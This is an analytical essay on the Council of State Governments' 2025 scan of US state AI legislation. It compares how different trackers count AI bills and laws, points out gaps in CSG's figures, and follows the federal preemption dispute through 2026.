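The number of bills is a reasonable measure of how much attention a legislature pays to AI, but it is an unsound measure of competitiveness because a subsidy, a ban and a bill that nobody debated all count the same. CSG could have improved it by counting enacted laws and grouping them by whether they fund or permit AI, restrict it, or do both, as the Texas act does.

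### CSG's advice to legislators

CSG ended with six takeaways for state legislators, as Government Technology reported them:

- Transparency and accountability are the "cornerstones" of AI governance.
- Human oversight should remain central.
- Protections for consumers and citizens are fundamental.
- The effects on workers need attention.
- Legislators cannot ignore environmental sustainability.
- States are leading while federal regulation remains limited.

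Some of this repeats CSG's 2023 principles, but human oversight, work and the environment are new. Discrimination no longer has its own heading, though StateScoop reported that officials in the scan still called for policies to prevent biased algorithms.

The indicators don't match the takeaways. CSG told legislators to protect the environment, yet a state scores higher for each new data centre and for generating more electricity, whether from wind or coal. None of the seven indicators measures transparency, human oversight or consumer protection, so a state could ignore the first five takeaways and still rank first. Competitiveness and good governance are separate matters, as CSG could point out, but a legislator who sees only the ranking will learn only about competitiveness.

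CSG advised lawmakers and their constituents to choose their own state's approach to AI, because an initiative that succeeds in one state may fail in another. It did not recommend a model law. This advice suits an organisation that takes no position on state bills, and it is sensible for many of the subjects in the scan. A training programme for Louisiana's education agencies has to fit those agencies, and a state with little spare electricity has good reason to treat data centres differently from one with plenty. The advice is less convincing for products that companies sell nationwide, since the same hiring software can harm applicants in Ohio and Oregon in the same way.

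In May 2025, the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, whose members run state governments' technology, had defended the states' freedom to choose. It argued that states could not wait for Congress and that they had written AI standards to meet their own needs. It warned that stopping them from enforcing those standards would undermine public services and the protection of residents' data.

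## How far can CSG's counts and conclusions be relied on?

CSG counted 252 AI measures for 2025, about a quarter of what several other trackers found. For 2023, by contrast, CSG South counted 227 bills, more than the software trade group BSA and about twice as many as NCSL.

On 27 September 2023, a few weeks before CSG South's briefing in Oklahoma, BSA (2023) published a count of more than 190 bills, or at least 191 according to Axios' *States fill the AI legislation void left by Congress* (2023). NCSL's *State Legislation Update* (2024) gives at least 115 bills and resolutions for the whole of 2023.

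NCSL's tracker held more than 1,000 bills for 2025, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Governing reported that they came from all 50 states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. Hayden cites a MultiState count of 1,136 bills, while MultiState's own page lists 1,200. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) used Vanderbilt Law School's VAILL database.

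| Year | Tracker | Introduced | Where | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CSG South | 227 | At least 39 states | Not given |
| 2023 | BSA | At least 191 | 31 states | 14 |
| 2023 | NCSL | At least 115, including resolutions | Not given | 27, including resolutions |
| 2025 | CSG, from Government Technology | 252 | States and territories | Not given |
| 2025 | NCSL, from Free State Foundation | Over 1,000 | 50 states, D.C. and two territories | Not given |
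| 2025 | MultiState, from Hayden | 1,136 | 50 states | 136 |
| 2025 | VAILL, from Consumer Federation of America | 1,065 | Not given | 219 |
| 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 42 states | About 9% |

The trackers' 2025 totals for AI laws range from about 20 to 219, even though laws should be easier to count than bills because each has a signature and a date. The wide range shows that the trackers disagree about what counts as an AI law.

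### Why the totals differ

Each tracker's count depends partly on the words it searches for. EPIC's *The State of State AI Laws* (2023) includes the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, which lets consumers opt out of profiling (automated analysis that predicts things about a person). A search for "artificial intelligence" could easily miss a law like that. BSA's count was fairly broad and included task forces, inventories of government systems and police use of AI.

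Trackers also differ on whether a bill must be mainly about AI to be counted. The Future of Privacy Forum looked for bills that could affect private companies and left out hundreds of others that mention AI only in passing, update criminal codes, fund training or set up task forces. It would have left out most of the Southern measures that CSG South presented in Oklahoma.

Suppose a legislature passes a resolution to study AI in schools, a privacy law with one section on profiling, and a budget that includes money for an AI chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum would count at most the privacy law. A tracker that searches for "artificial intelligence" might find the resolution and the budget but miss the privacy law. A tracker that includes anything related to AI would report that all three measures passed.

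Resolutions have a large effect on success rates. They usually don't need a governor's signature, and many only express a wish or order a study. NCSL found far fewer proposals in 2023 than BSA did, but it counted 27 successes to BSA's 14. NCSL's success rate was therefore up to 23%, compared with BSA's 7%, and resolutions probably explain much of the difference.

Counts also depend on their cut-off dates. Governor Newsom signed California's AB 302, the inventory law among CSG's examples, in October 2023, after BSA had published its count. *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, stops at 30 September 2025 and includes bills carried over from 2024. A tracker that left out those bills and continued through December could also reasonably call its result a count for 2025. Dates can't explain much of the gap between BSA and CSG South, though,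 because the two counts are only weeks apart and CSG South found bills in eight more states.

Adding up topic counts can also overstate the number of bills. Slides from NCSL (2025) sort the year's bills by topic, and the largest topics are private-sector use (475), government (251) and criminal use (195). The 17 largest counts add up to 2,223, roughly double the number of bills in NCSL's tracker, so NCSL must assign many bills to more than one topic.

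Trackers can produce similar counts when they look for similar things. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the United States*, a study from Virginia Commonwealth University, found nearly 900 bills for 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed. The Beeck Center found 894 bills, of which 126 passed, for much the same period.

### What does the figure of 252 cover?

CSG announced its 2025 scan as a study of legislation that supports the AI industry, so the 252 measures may be only the supportive ones. Government Technology lends this some support by describing one of CSG's competitiveness indicators as the introduction of AI legislation "to support development". A narrow definition would also explain why the total is so far below NCSL's.

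The scan's wording suggests otherwise. According to StateScoop's *States are racing to legislate AI as the tech outpaces federal action*, CSG wrote of "252 AI-related measures", with no mention of support, and cited the number as proof that AI was a top legislative priority. CSG discussed 2025 measures including North Carolina's bill against rent-setting algorithms and North Dakota's disclaimer for political media. It would be odd for CSG to discuss these at length and leave them out of the total.

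CSG probably counted bills that were mainly about AI, whether they helped the industry or restrained it, but its total of 252 doesn't prove this. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 210 bills and Dawson and colleagues counted 260, so a selective list of ordinary AI bills, including restrictive ones, can fall in this range. A count of only supportive bills could also plausibly reach 252, since NCSL listed 100 bills on appropriations and 127 on education and training.

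CSG must have used a broader definition when it mentioned "thousands" of AI bills elsewhere in the scan. MultiState counted fewer than 200 bills for 2023, more than 600 for 2024 and 1,200 for 2025, or about 2,000 in all, so CSG's claim is roughly right if it counted the same way.

CSG's finding that 12 states had not yet enacted AI legislation also needs care, because the 12 may be only the states that passed no AI law in 2025. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, report that 38 states enacted roughly 100 AI laws in 2025 alone, which leaves exactly 12 that enacted none. The number of states that have *ever* passed an AI law should be higher than 38, unless every state with an older law also passed one in 2025. If CSG's 12 does refer only to 2025, the apparent rise from 17 states in 2023 to 38 in 2025 compares a five-year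 count with a one-year count. The match between the two figures could be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to quote the rise as a trend.

### Four states missing from CSG's national list

CSG's national office counted 17 states with AI laws, all of which Wright and Souers named. Their list does not include Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia or West Virginia, though CSG South had presented AI measures from those four states two months earlier.

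At least two of the four measures passed, so they conflict with the national count, which covers only enacted bills. Arkansas's SB 656 (2019) created a task force on data sharing, which later issued a report, and Alabama's limits on facial recognition became law in 2022. Georgia's HB 203, on eye assessments, and West Virginia's HB 3214, on the road survey, appear to have become law in 2023, although JD Supra's *Legislative Responses to Recent Developments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists both as proposals.

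All four dates fall within the five years that Wright and Souers covered, so the national office must have missed the laws or decided that they didn't count. A strict definition might exclude Arkansas, where the task force considered AI as one of several tools. But Alabama's rule on facial recognition is much more clearly an AI law than the general privacy laws on the national list, and it is hard to think of a definition that would include those laws but exclude Alabama's.

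CSG's count of 17 states is best read as a minimum. Adding Alabama and Arkansas makes it 19, adding Georgia and West Virginia would make it 21, and including Michigan and Minnesota for their deepfake laws would make it 23. The count of 29 laws is probably further off, since NCSL found 27 enacted or adopted measures in 2023 alone, even if some of those were resolutions.

The 2023 survey could still help a legislator looking for a model, because the laws it lists are real. Its errors matter most to someone who wants to know which states had *no* AI law, because a state's absence from the list is weak evidence that it had none.

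### CSG and the fight over federal preemption

CSG published its scan during a dispute about whether states should regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The White House then issued an AI action plan that, according to Government Technology, threatened the federal funding of states whose AI laws the administration considered restrictive.

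By the day the scan came out, Republicans in Congress were trying again to stop states from enforcing AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump wanted them to put the ban in the annual defence bill or pass it separately. The defence bill went ahead without the ban, and on 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order instead.

Trump's order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws the department considered onerous, and made some federal broadband money depend on whether a state had such laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions that included child safety and states' own use of AI. The last exception would protect much of what CSG counts, such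 as inventories of government systems.

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, and a court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about the order itself. But the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can still make a legislature drop a bill, which a count of enacted laws would not show.

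CSG joined NCSL, the National League of Cities, the US Conference of Mayors and the state technology officers' association (NASCIO) in a statement against the executive order. NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* defends the states' record, crediting years of working groups, public hearings and "careful drafting" with bipartisan laws to protect children, prevent fraud and safeguard privacy.

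CSG can sign such a statement and still take no position on any state's bill. But it has a stake in who should regulate AI, because its members are state governments, which pay its dues and would lose power under preemption. Several of the scan's conclusions suit them: states are leading, each state should choose its own path, and differences between state laws may even help partnerships with companies. The last conclusion deserves the most caution because there is so little evidence for it.

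The counts show less sign of bias. CSG could have exaggerated state activity by using NCSL's total of more than 1,000 bills, but it published a figure a quarter of that size. It also omitted Alabama and Arkansas, which made the states look less active than they were. Carelessness or shifting definitions explain these errors better than self-interest does.

Other trackers have interests of their own. BSA, whose members sell software, used its 2023 count to call for a national law on high-risk AI. The Free State Foundation cited NCSL's numbers as evidence that lawmakers were regulating a technology they had barely had time to understand. State officials can present a large number of introduced bills as leadership, while industry groups can present it as a burden.

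### Is there a patchwork?

Trump argues for a single federal standard on the grounds that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and that "China will easily catch us in the AI race". In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) makes the more practical argument that a company operating in many states faces different definitions, duties and enforcement in each, which raises its costs and leaves it unsure what the law requires. Some proposals would also make developers broadly liable for what users do with their systems.

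The states and their allies reply that most of the bills in the patchwork of state AI legislation failed. The Consumer Federation of America noted that only 21% of the AI bills active in 2025 became law. It also noted that the five states with the most AI bills were Texas, New York, Illinois, California and Maryland, so Democratic states aren't the only ones pursuing AI legislation. Hayden found that few of the enacted laws regulate AI developers or deployers, and argued that Congress could use the state laws as a starting point for a federal one.

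This is a good answer to anyone who cites 1,000 bills as 1,000 burdens, since no company has to comply with a bill that died in committee. It is a weaker answer to Jones, because the cost to a company depends on how many demanding laws apply to it and how much they conflict. A few laws in large states could be expensive even if every other state did nothing. Neither CSG's count of 252 nor MultiState's count of 1,136 measures that cost. A better test would be to list every duty that the maker of one product, such as software that ranks job applicants, owes in each state.

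The states' strongest argument is that the 2025 moratorium would have suspended state rules before there was a federal standard to replace them, so residents of states with AI laws would have lost protections. The argument is weaker against a federal law that sets substantive duties of its own, which members of Congress began drafting in 2026.

### State laws and Congress in 2026

States kept pursuing AI legislation after the executive order. By 20 March 2026, lawmakers in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced more than 800 AI bills, according to NCSL figures cited by the Free State Foundation. Only 46 states held regular sessions that year; Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota did not. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had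 warned them not to.

California enacted several laws on chatbots and digital replicas (AI-made copies of a person's voice or likeness), as Jones reported in December. Illinois passed a law requiring certain large developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, to have independent audits. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its comprehensive act with a narrower one, though Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Summary of 2026 Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026) still called regulating advances in AI and other information technology a strong priority for the legislature.

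The Illinois law would be difficult to place in CSG's 2025 scan. It affects only a handful of companies, but it may well matter more to the development of AI than dozens of bills on school policies or campaign advertisements. CSG's totals would count it the same as any one of those bills.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

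By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law broadly preempting state AI laws. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but think a federal standard could follow. State legislatures will also open their 2027 sessions around January, without knowing which of their laws such a standard would displace.

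CSG does not appear to have published a national survey of AI legislation since the November 2025 scan, which predates the executive order, the Illinois audit law and Colorado's replacement act. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) is more recent, with summaries of bills from the current sessions as of 3 August, so it does not show which bills governors signed in the autumn.
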